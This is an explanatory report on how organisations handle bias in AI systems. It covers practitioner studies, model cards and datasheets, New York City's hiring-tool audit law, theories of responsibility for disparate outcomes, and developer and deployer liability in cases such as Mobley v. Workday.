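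Academic research at the time focused on correcting models trained on fixed datasets, but most interviewees thought improving the data was more important. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed more high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect essays from without paying people to score them all.

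Many teams also lacked the demographic data they needed to compare groups. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team decided not to use the tool, which was unreliable and could have introduced its own bias.

Holstein and colleagues approached teams whose products had attracted bad publicity, so their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the obstacles that committed people faced than of how much people across the industry cared. The survey spread through contacts and social media, so its percentages don't describe the whole industry either.

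### What has changed since

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" includes privacy, safety and transparency as well as fairness. All nine authors have published studies of this kind, so they are partly assessing their own work.

Researchers have found that practitioners have become more aware of algorithmic fairness. The best evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023 and heard that companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Other comparisons use different people in different years, so part of the apparent change may be due to differences in who took part.

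Responsible-AI work has also become more professional. Before 2023, a team might test for bias only after a scandal or because one employee insisted. Many later studies describe specialist jobs and regular testing procedures, and some teams now consider possible bias while still formulating the problem. More practitioners use free software for measuring fairness, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360.

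Training has not kept up, and more than 120 of the studies report that even people responsible for this work often lack the necessary expertise, which can lead them to misuse the tools. Some practitioners calculated every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. Others deleted the column recording sex and thought they had dealt with the bias, although other columns can act as proxies for sex.

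More than 120 studies also describe a lack of support from employers, and over 100 found that tools or guidelines were too general for the task. For instance, many toolkits test a model's predictions but offer little help with choosing what the model should predict or labelling data. These totals combine studies from different years, so they don't show whether the problems are becoming less common.

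Most of this evidence is self-reported, with interviews as the main method in 106 of the studies and an average of 27 participants. Only two studies ran controlled experiments. The research is also heavily Western. The review reports in one place that 130 studies, about 80% of the total, had participants from the United States, but elsewhere it gives the American share as 38%, so the proportion is unclear. Only nine studies included participants from Asia.

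Interviews are a good way to find out why a team made a particular choice. A data scientist can explain why her team abandoned a target, what else it considered and whether anyone objected. But her account may be incomplete, because she may have forgotten details or may want to protect her employer or herself. Passi and Barocas had a stronger basis for their conclusions because one of them was present while the team worked.

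Researchers cannot establish from an interview how a choice affected the people the system scored. If a manager says her company's fairness reviews work, researchers still need error rates for its models with and without the reviews. A company could introduce reviews for a random half of its teams and then compare disparities in all the models from both groups. Without such a comparison, a rise in the number of specialists and toolkits is not evidence of fairer decisions.

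### Incentives and the position of ethics teams

Staff who work on responsible AI often depend on product teams for time and money. Deng and colleagues report that deadlines sometimes limit these staff to superficial tests, and that managers resist tests that would delay a launch. Startups find it harder than large companies to make room for the work because they are under pressure to survive. A few companies now count careful documentation towards employees' performance targets, which gives employees an incentive that people in earlier studies usually lacked.

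Practitioners who want more support for responsible AI often tell managers that it protects the company's reputation and saves money in the long run. This can work, but some studies found that companies then adopted ethical practices only where these suited their commercial interests. A legal requirement or a customer's demand gives practitioners an argument that does not depend on a manager's view of long-term profits.

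Specialist posts can also be insecure. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from its AI laboratory to its public policy department. Some people inside the company were concerned that the team would become less independent. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reports that Chloé Bakalar left the company. 波波夫 (2026), in *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*, a commentary from Tencent's research institute, adds that OpenAI will no longer have a single chief ethics officer and that Meta broke up its separate responsible-AI team in 2023.

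These reports concern reorganisations and one resignation, and contain no measurements of the companies' products. Moving specialists into product teams could involve them earlier, when the teams are still choosing targets and data, but it could also leave the specialists with less time and a manager whose main concern is the launch date.

### Work with general-purpose models

Most of the studies in the review concern models that a company trains for one purpose. Far fewer examine work with general-purpose models, such as large language models. Deng and colleagues think it is unclear whether the older findings apply to this work, and they call for studies inside the leading AI laboratories.

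A general-purpose model changes where problem formulation happens. The call-centre company in the earlier example could instruct a language model to pick good applicants instead of choosing a target variable. The meaning of "good" would then depend partly on the wording of the instruction and partly on how another company had trained the model. The hiring experiments showed that small changes to an instruction can create or remove a racial gap, so whoever writes the instruction is making a design decision, perhaps without realising it.

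Teams that use these models have told researchers that they find it hard to define a fair output when a model can write almost anything. Information is also divided between companies, so a company that wants to test for bias may need records that another holds. The model's developer may never see the data of the people affected, and the company that builds a product on the model may know little about how the developer trained it. Passi and Barocas could follow every change of target at CarCorp from inside one corporate group, but a researcher studying a hiring product built on a language model might need access to the model's developer, the product's supplier and the employer.

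## Whether documentation and audit rules make organisations answerable

The reasons CarCorp's team kept changing its target variable are known only because a researcher was working alongside the team. Documentation rules ask developers to record such choices as they make them, and audit rules bring in someone to examine the result. Both are meant to give a forum, in Bovens's sense, something to judge.

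### Four kinds of record

A datasheet describes a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from datasheets for electronic components. The people who made the dataset explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the records, which uses they advise against, and who maintains it. The main readers are developers deciding whether to train a model on it. A datasheet for the call-centre company's files might include warnings that the labels were supervisors' ratings and that few of the employees were over 50.

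A model card does a similar job for a trained model, usually in a page or two. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) asked developers to state what a model is for, how they tested it, and how well it performs for different groups and combinations of groups. A card for Microsoft's face software in 2017 would have listed its error rate for women with darker skin as well as its overall accuracy. If the developer publishes the card, customers, regulators and the public can read it.

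In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, described how a company's own auditors can examine an AI system before launch. The auditors define the system's purpose and possible harms, map who builds it and whom it affects, collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, and test the system. They then weigh the risks and plan how to reduce them, which helps the company decide whether to launch. Internal auditors can examine data and plans that outsiders never see. But they work for the company they are judging, and the public may never read their report.

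In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation considers whom a system could affect, and how badly, before adopting it. Canada's federal government requires one for many automated decisions. Officials answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. Departments publish the results. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2026, first published in 2019) proposed that private companies write impact statements too, because American legislators seemed reluctant to regulate AI. It also called for codes of conduct and protection for whistleblowers, since trade secrecy often keeps outsiders from examining the software.

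### Gaps in the forms

Developers often leave out the parts of model documentation that matter most for fairness. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, although those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Around three-quarters of the cards described the model's training, but fewer than one in five had anything under limitations or evaluation.

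Popular datasets tend to have fuller documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets on the same site had every recommended section, compared with 8% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Dataset creators generally wrote least in the section on considerations for using the data, where they would discuss bias.

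Both studies measured whether developers had written something, which is easier than checking whether it was true. They also covered openly shared material, so they are weak evidence about commercial hiring tools. A company can complete all its documentation without anyone being required to respond to what it reveals. Deng and colleagues report that documentation has become more common in industry, but want regulators to put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance".

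### Testing named companies again

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test of face software. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) compares the three companies named in the first study with two it had not tested, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the share of faces each product misclassified.

| | Women with darker skin, 2017 | Women with darker skin, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
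| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not publicly named, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

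This is good evidence that public criticism can get a company to fix a product without a law requiring it. It isn't proof, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their software may have been improving too. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have improved its results on those faces more than on others. The method also depends on outsiders being able to send photographs to a product and check the answers. An applicant can't do that with the software an employer uses to rank her.

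### New York City's bias audits

Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer in New York City that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

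The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 45% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30/45, or 0.67. That is below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer can keep using the tool if it publishes the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply.

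When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who work for an audit firm, argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio is 0.25.

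The rules also leave much to the auditor. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. An auditor who tests only the tool would miss any bias that recruiters add when they override it.

### What silence means

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its score as the only factor in a decision, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score a weight of 40%, and a written test and a reference 30% each, therefore needs an audit. Another employer using the same software doesn't need one if it gives the score 30% and the written test 40%. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and Gaebler and colleagues call this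 discretion "unfettered".

In late 2023, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The search can't establish that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Compliance would be 90% if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, including all 18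 that posted audits, but 9% if it covered 200.

The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law may have caused this change, which could make hiring there more or less fair, depending on how biased the company's recruiters are.

### What the published audits contain

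Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but this offers little reassurance because employers did not publish every audit. Auditors told another team of researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer, for unknown reasons, took down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search.

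Employers have a motive to hide bad results. A rejected applicant or the EEOC could use a low impact ratio as evidence of disparate impact, even though the ratio itself doesn't breach Local Law 144. Fines under the city's law run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. An employer that expects a 1% chance of the maximum fine faces an average cost of about $5,500, which its lawyers may consider cheaper than publishing evidence that could be used in a lawsuit.

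*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This result is closer to the earlier one than it looks, because it counts audits and the earlier one counts ratios. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex.

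Missing demographic data makes even a good ratio hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors left these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), depending on how many of the unidentified applicants belong to the group and how many of those were selected.

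For example, if a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. But another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 90/300, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it advanced them all, the women's rate would be 63% and the ratio 1.27. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

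Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the audit reports used it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which can't show anything about how the tool treats people. Employers may also rely on records pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so the audit on a company's website may include few or none of its own applicants.

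### Enforcement

The department depends mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department had received few complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined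 the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints in the period. But applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using, so the low number doesn't show that employers were obeying the law.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and the city has since given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a research and analytics division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools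 affect employees. These changes give the department a better chance of finding violations. Whether employers change their behaviour will depend on whether the department penalises violations, and as of mid-2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144.

The city's oversight of its own software has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reports that another state audit highlighted the city's reliance on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

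### Do audits lend approval without scrutiny?

Critics fear that weak audits are worse than none because they let a company advertise a clean result that nobody has tested properly. They call this "audit washing", and there are examples in New York. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had recorded a failure. A supplier said its audit had ensured that its screening was free of "any biases". An applicant who read that claim might trust the tool more than if it had never been audited.

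Defenders of auditing reply that these failures come from the design of the law, and that audits work when auditors are independent, have access to the system, and can trigger penalties. The best evidence on independence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

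New York's Local Law 144 forbids auditors to have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them. The Gujarat result suggests that this matters, though it may not carry over fully to hiring, because a factory in Gujarat had a legal limit to meet and Local Law 144 sets no limit on disparities. If an honest auditor reported a ratio of 0.4, the city could not use this law to make the employer change anything.

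Higher fines would make it riskier to hide an audit, but they would also give employers a stronger reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them. Wright and colleagues would therefore define the tools the law covers by what they do, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, however much weight the employer gives the results. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they start using a tool. An employer found using a tool without a registered audit would clearly be in breach, and officials would no longer have to guess why its website showed no audit.

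A broader audit could also examine who in the company reviews the results and what they do about them. Lam and colleagues, who carry out such audits themselves, add checks of governance and risk assessment to the impact ratios in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). This would help with the empty forms if the auditor confirms that the reviews take place.

Access is harder to arrange because most employers rent their hiring tools. Auditors have told researchers that they struggled to get the data they needed. Amsterdam and Lighthouse Reports showed that outsiders can have tests run on confidential records without seeing them. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors could similarly test hiring software remotely without seeing its inner workings, but that requires the supplier's cooperation. New York's law places its duties on employers. The training data and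 the model usually belong to a supplier, which has no duty under that law to help the auditor and may be based outside the city.

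## Arguments about who is responsible for a disparate outcome

An audit can show that a hiring tool disadvantages women without settling who should be held responsible. The supplier built the model, the employer chose to use it, and a recruiter rejected the applicants. Each can blame the other two. How the law divides fault is a separate question from who deserves blame or who should remedy the harm.

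### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 Nissenbaum published an article on why people so rarely answer for harm done with computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) restates her argument and applies it to machine learning. Nissenbaum started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through some faulty action. An accountable person then steps forward to answer for the harm. She described four barriers that keep people from doing so.

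The problem of "many hands" is that responsibility is hard to assign when many people contribute to a system. In a software company, separate teams write separate parts of a program, and the finished program depends on other companies' software and hardware. Machine learning involves still more people, since one group may define the task, another train the model and another monitor it. Many projects also start from a model that others have already trained, which is itself the work of many people. Bias from a dataset can grow when developers later choose between models, so it may have no single source.

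Programmers also treat "bugs" as a natural hazard of large programs, for which nobody is at fault. This excuse no longer holds once a tool exists that would catch an error, because leaving the error in is then careless. Machine learning has made the excuse more plausible, since no useful model is perfect. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can say of any mistake that they predicted it. But suppose the detector makes 60 mistakes on 1,000 patients, 40 of them among 900 people with lighter skin and 20 among 100 people with darker skin. The error rates are about 4% and 20%. The developers predicted the total, but the difference between the groups depends partly on whose pictures they collected and whether they tested each group.

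People use the computer as a scapegoat when it takes over a task that a person used to be responsible for. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. In machine learning, people can blame the mathematics in the same way. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, which defended COMPAS by citing the conflict between fairness measures. The conflict is real, but people at the company still chose which measure to satisfy. A company can also blame chance when the order of the training records affects who gets rejected, although it could have compared several models.

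The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for the results, often in terms that customers accept with a click. Secrecy helps companies avoid responsibility, and Katyal notes that courts have refused to let defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them. Cooper and colleagues add that a maker can blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

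The barriers to accountability can weaken. Many computer scientists traced discrimination to biased data and tried to correct it, instead of dismissing it as an unavoidable feature of machine learning. Cooper and colleagues find this encouraging. It shows that the computer scientists accepted the problem as theirs to fix, but not that they answered to the people it harmed.

### The person nearest the failure

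*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when nobody else accepts responsibility, the blame for a system can fall on a person who barely controlled it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. It started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American headlines focused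 on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that the designers had divided control between people and machines while responsibility stayed with the pilots.

A welfare office that calls its caseworkers the safeguard against a biased score makes them the people to blame if one leads to an unfair decision. How often offices then blame them is unclear, because Elish's evidence comes from a few well-publicised accidents. She expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of such events, and offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When the public learned of them, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already traced the fault to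 the software, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians.

Disparate outcomes tend to emerge slowly, from statistics on thousands of decisions in which no single employee stands out. A caseworker is probably more exposed to blame when one claimant complains, because hers may be the only name the claimant knows. According to an essay on AIhub, such employees also correct a system's mistakes unnoticed, and the software gets the credit. If a caseworker catches 30 of 40 wrong flags, her office may report that its new tool led to only ten errors.

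### Five grounds for responsibility

The invented hospital from the discussion of medical costs shows how the usual grounds for responsibility can point to different parties. It has two groups of 100 equally ill patients, but patients in group B cost less to treat because they find it harder to get appointments. The developer chose cost as the target variable. The hospital set the threshold at $12,000 because it could pay for 70 places. A nurse enrols the patients above the threshold and may admit five others at her discretion.

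| | Group A admitted | Group B admitted |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 50 | 20 |
| If the developer had predicted illness (70 places) | 35 | 35 |
| If the hospital had set the threshold at $8,000 (100 places) | 50 | 50 |
| If the nurse had given all five extra places to group B | 50 | 25 |

Measuring responsibility by causal contribution makes the developer and the hospital each responsible for the whole gap of 30, because either could have closed it. Their shares add up to 60, twice the actual gap, so the outcome can't be divided into percentages by cause. This measure also makes too many people responsible. Patients in group B who missed appointments helped lower their group's costs, but it would be perverse to blame them.

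Considering who had control over the choice leaves fewer candidates for responsibility. The developer could have changed the target without adding places. The hospital would have had to pay for 30 more places to close the gap by changing the threshold, but it could also have asked for a different model. The nurse could have reduced the gap by five.

Knowledge matters because ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have found out. The developer knew that its model predicted cost. The hospital had medical records and could have compared patients with the same score, as Obermeyer's team did at a real hospital. The nurse sees patients one at a time and can't see the pattern. The hospital would bear more of the blame if the developer had explained in writing that the score measured cost and not illness, and less if the developer had sold the score as a measure of medical need.

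Benefiting from an outcome is a weak reason to blame someone for it. The developer earns fees, but 15 patients in group A also gained places they would not have had if the model had predicted illness, and they did nothing wrong. The developer's profit is a better reason to ask it to help pay for a remedy than to blame it.

Someone who is not to blame, such as a hospital manager who started last week, can still be responsible because they are able to repair the harm. Only the developer can change the model for every hospital that uses it, and only this hospital can contact the 15 patients in group B who missed out. Cooper and colleagues favour making those best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even if nobody can prove fault, so that victims don't bear the cost of bad luck. The drawback is that a careful developer may pay as much as a careless one.

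On these grounds, the developer and the hospital have a lot to explain, while the nurse has little to explain unless she turned away someone who was obviously very ill when she still had places to give.

### Responsibility without blame

None of the three made it hard for group B to get appointments in the first place. The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought ordinary ideas of blame were poorly suited to such background conditions. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) defines structural injustice as a wrong that arises when many people and institutions, pursuing their own aims within accepted rules, together expose a large group to domination or deprivation while giving others power or advantages.

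Her example is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which used a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which relied on numerous subcontractors. A factory owner near insolvency could say that competition determined what he paid workers, and a shopper could say that she had nothing to do with their wages.

Under what Young calls the liability model, an investigator finds who is to blame for a harm that departed from an acceptable normal state. Under her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they only followed normal practice. This responsibility mainly concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. At the invented hospital, an investigator using the liability model would ask who chose cost and what they should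 have known. Under Young's model, responsibility also extends to insurers, employers and transport authorities, who could make it easier for group B to see a doctor.

Young wanted to reserve blame for people who deserve it, such as managers who have workers beaten. But she thought blame was a poor way to organise reform, because people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and in a structural injustice they can always find someone. She also held that victims share the responsibility, since they have the strongest interest in change and know the conditions best. Giving victims this responsibility is safe only if nobody later uses it to blame them. Cooper and colleagues warn that when users help design a system, its makers can shift the blame for harm onto them. Amsterdam's welfare recipients, who suggested changes to a model and then advised the city to abandon it, would have been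 easy to blame in this way.

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, apply Young's model to medical software. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much money per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Developers who choose projects based on available funding and data may neglect sickle cell anaemia without intending any harm. Lin and Chen conclude that responsibility for fairness extends well beyond software engineers. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) also draws on Young to argue that current work on algorithmic fairness leaves out structural injustice.

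*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) objects that Young's model leads people to play down culpability, in this case that of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. In the hospital example, if the developer knew that cost understated group B's illness and used it anyway, calling the result structural would play down the company's culpability. Young's model is also hard to act on, because most people contribute to more injustices than they have time to fight. She suggested that those with more power over a process bear more responsibility for it, but left open how people should choose between causes.

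### Whether tracing dissolves responsibility

A socio-technical explanation of the hospital's gap includes the developer, the hospital, the nurse, the insurers and the buses. Critics worry that listing so many contributors leaves nobody responsible. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that organisations increasingly separate acting from understanding and judging from deciding. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) accepts that a causal chain can produce injustice even when nobody at any point in it is to blame, but still holds data scientists and decision-makers responsible for the social consequences of their systems.

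The reply is that tracing decisions increases the number of people who must answer for an outcome. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) calls for tracing responsibility through everyone who contributed to an action, including the people whose judgement shaped the model. A patient who knows only that "the algorithm" rejected her has nobody to question. Once she knows how the programme works, she can ask the developer why the algorithm predicted cost, and the hospital why it never compared the scores with its own records. The two may have to split a fixed sum in compensation, but the hospital's responsibility does not reduce the developer's, because each failed to correct a problem that it could have corrected.

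This is a good answer to the question of who ought to respond, but people may behave differently when they share a duty. Suppose a hospital would check for bias 90% of the time if it knew nobody else was checking. If three organisations share the duty, each might rely on the others and check only 40% of the time. The chance that nobody checks would then rise from 10% to about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Giving each organisation a specific check to perform would reduce this risk.

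Tracing responsibility also requires records and someone with the power to demand them. Obermeyer's team could identify the algorithm's flawed prediction target but not the person who proposed it. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the government resigned even though a parliamentary committee blamed several institutions, but only years after an internal warning. The worry is therefore justified where nobody keeps records or has the job of asking for them. Blaming only the software would not help in those cases either.

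### When a model's maker does not know its uses

The hospital's developer knew what its product was for, but *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the makers of general-purpose models often cannot foresee how others will use them. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know a model's limitations but not its uses, and no one controls the whole chain of companies between the model and the final user. Placing every duty on one company would therefore make it responsible for things it could not know or control.

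Companies also see little of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, which are standing instructions to a language model. Each company in a chain can add its own, often without seeing those that others have added. If the model then shows bias, a company can't tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination.

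Suppose a hiring tool favours men by 1 percentage point with either the supplier's prompt or the employer's alone, by 8 points with both, and by 0 with neither. Six of the eight points come from combining the prompts. Finding this out takes four tests, one for each combination of prompts being on or off, and adding a third company's prompt would require eight tests. An employer that can't remove the supplier's prompt can run only two of the four. The supplier could run all four if the employer shared its prompt, which is a reason to expect the supplier to offer the tests and the employer to cooperate.

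Not knowing its particular customers only partly excuses the maker of a language model. The maker can't anticipate every use, but screening job applications is an obvious one, and outside researchers have already tested many models for it. The maker could do the same, publish the results and warn customers about instructions that create a gap between groups. It has a better excuse when the use is obscure.

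Some of the ignorance also comes from how companies deal with each other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) stresses that people with agency create AI supply chains, so they could arrange for more information to pass along them. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that where companies communicate poorly, a flaw in a model update can spread to many products. An employer might audit its hiring tool in January and not learn that the maker, unaware of the audit, changed the underlying model in March. If the maker warned its customers of each change, they would know when to test again.

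*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a company as the owner of a finished system does not in itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. Making the last company in the chain answer for everything would be simpler, but an employer may be unable to correct a language model's training, and it would be unfair to blame it for flaws there that it could not have discovered. The employer does, however, decide whether to reject applicants with a tool it cannot test.

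## How courts and laws divide liability between developers and deployers

When a hiring tool discriminates against an applicant, the employer, the tool's developer or both may have to pay, depending on where she lives and which law she uses. Most discrimination law predates hiring software and was written with employers, lenders and landlords in mind. Newer laws also give developers duties, but these mostly concern documents and procedures, and an applicant usually can't sue over them herself.

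| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who can enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employment law | Employers and their agents | No intentional discrimination, no unjustified disparate impact | Applicants and the EEOC | In force, but the EEOC has retreated from disparate impact |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Developers and deployers | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | State attorney general | Repealed before it applied |
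| Colorado's 2026 act | Developers and deployers | Documentation, notice, explanation, human review | State attorney general | Due to apply from 1 January 2027, with enforcement paused |
| California's privacy rules | Larger businesses that use the software | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal | State privacy agency and attorney general | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Data governance, documentation, oversight, monitoring | National authorities | Negotiators agreed to delay the hiring and credit duties to December 2027 |

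### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, in a federal court in California. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every application had failed.

Workday was not itself hiring for any of those jobs, so Mobley's lawyers had to explain why employment law applied to it. Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that this could cover Workday, because its customers had allegedly handed it the task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, which employers traditionally do themselves. It made no difference to her that software did this work instead of a person. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claims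 of intentional discrimination, but she let the disparate impact claims proceed.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore established that a supplier can be liable as an agent, but did not decide whether Workday was one. It still matters a great deal to applicants because, without the agent theory, each would have to sue employers one at a time, often without knowing which had used the software.

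On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claims proceed as a collective action that people over 40 can choose to join. The ruling is preliminary and she can reverse it, but it allowed the lawyers to notify applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

Lin's next major ruling, on 22 June 2026, widened the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that, over Workday's objection, she held that California's discrimination laws could protect people in other states who applied for jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also let proceed a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act that the software screens people out using proxies for illness, such as employment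 gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it.

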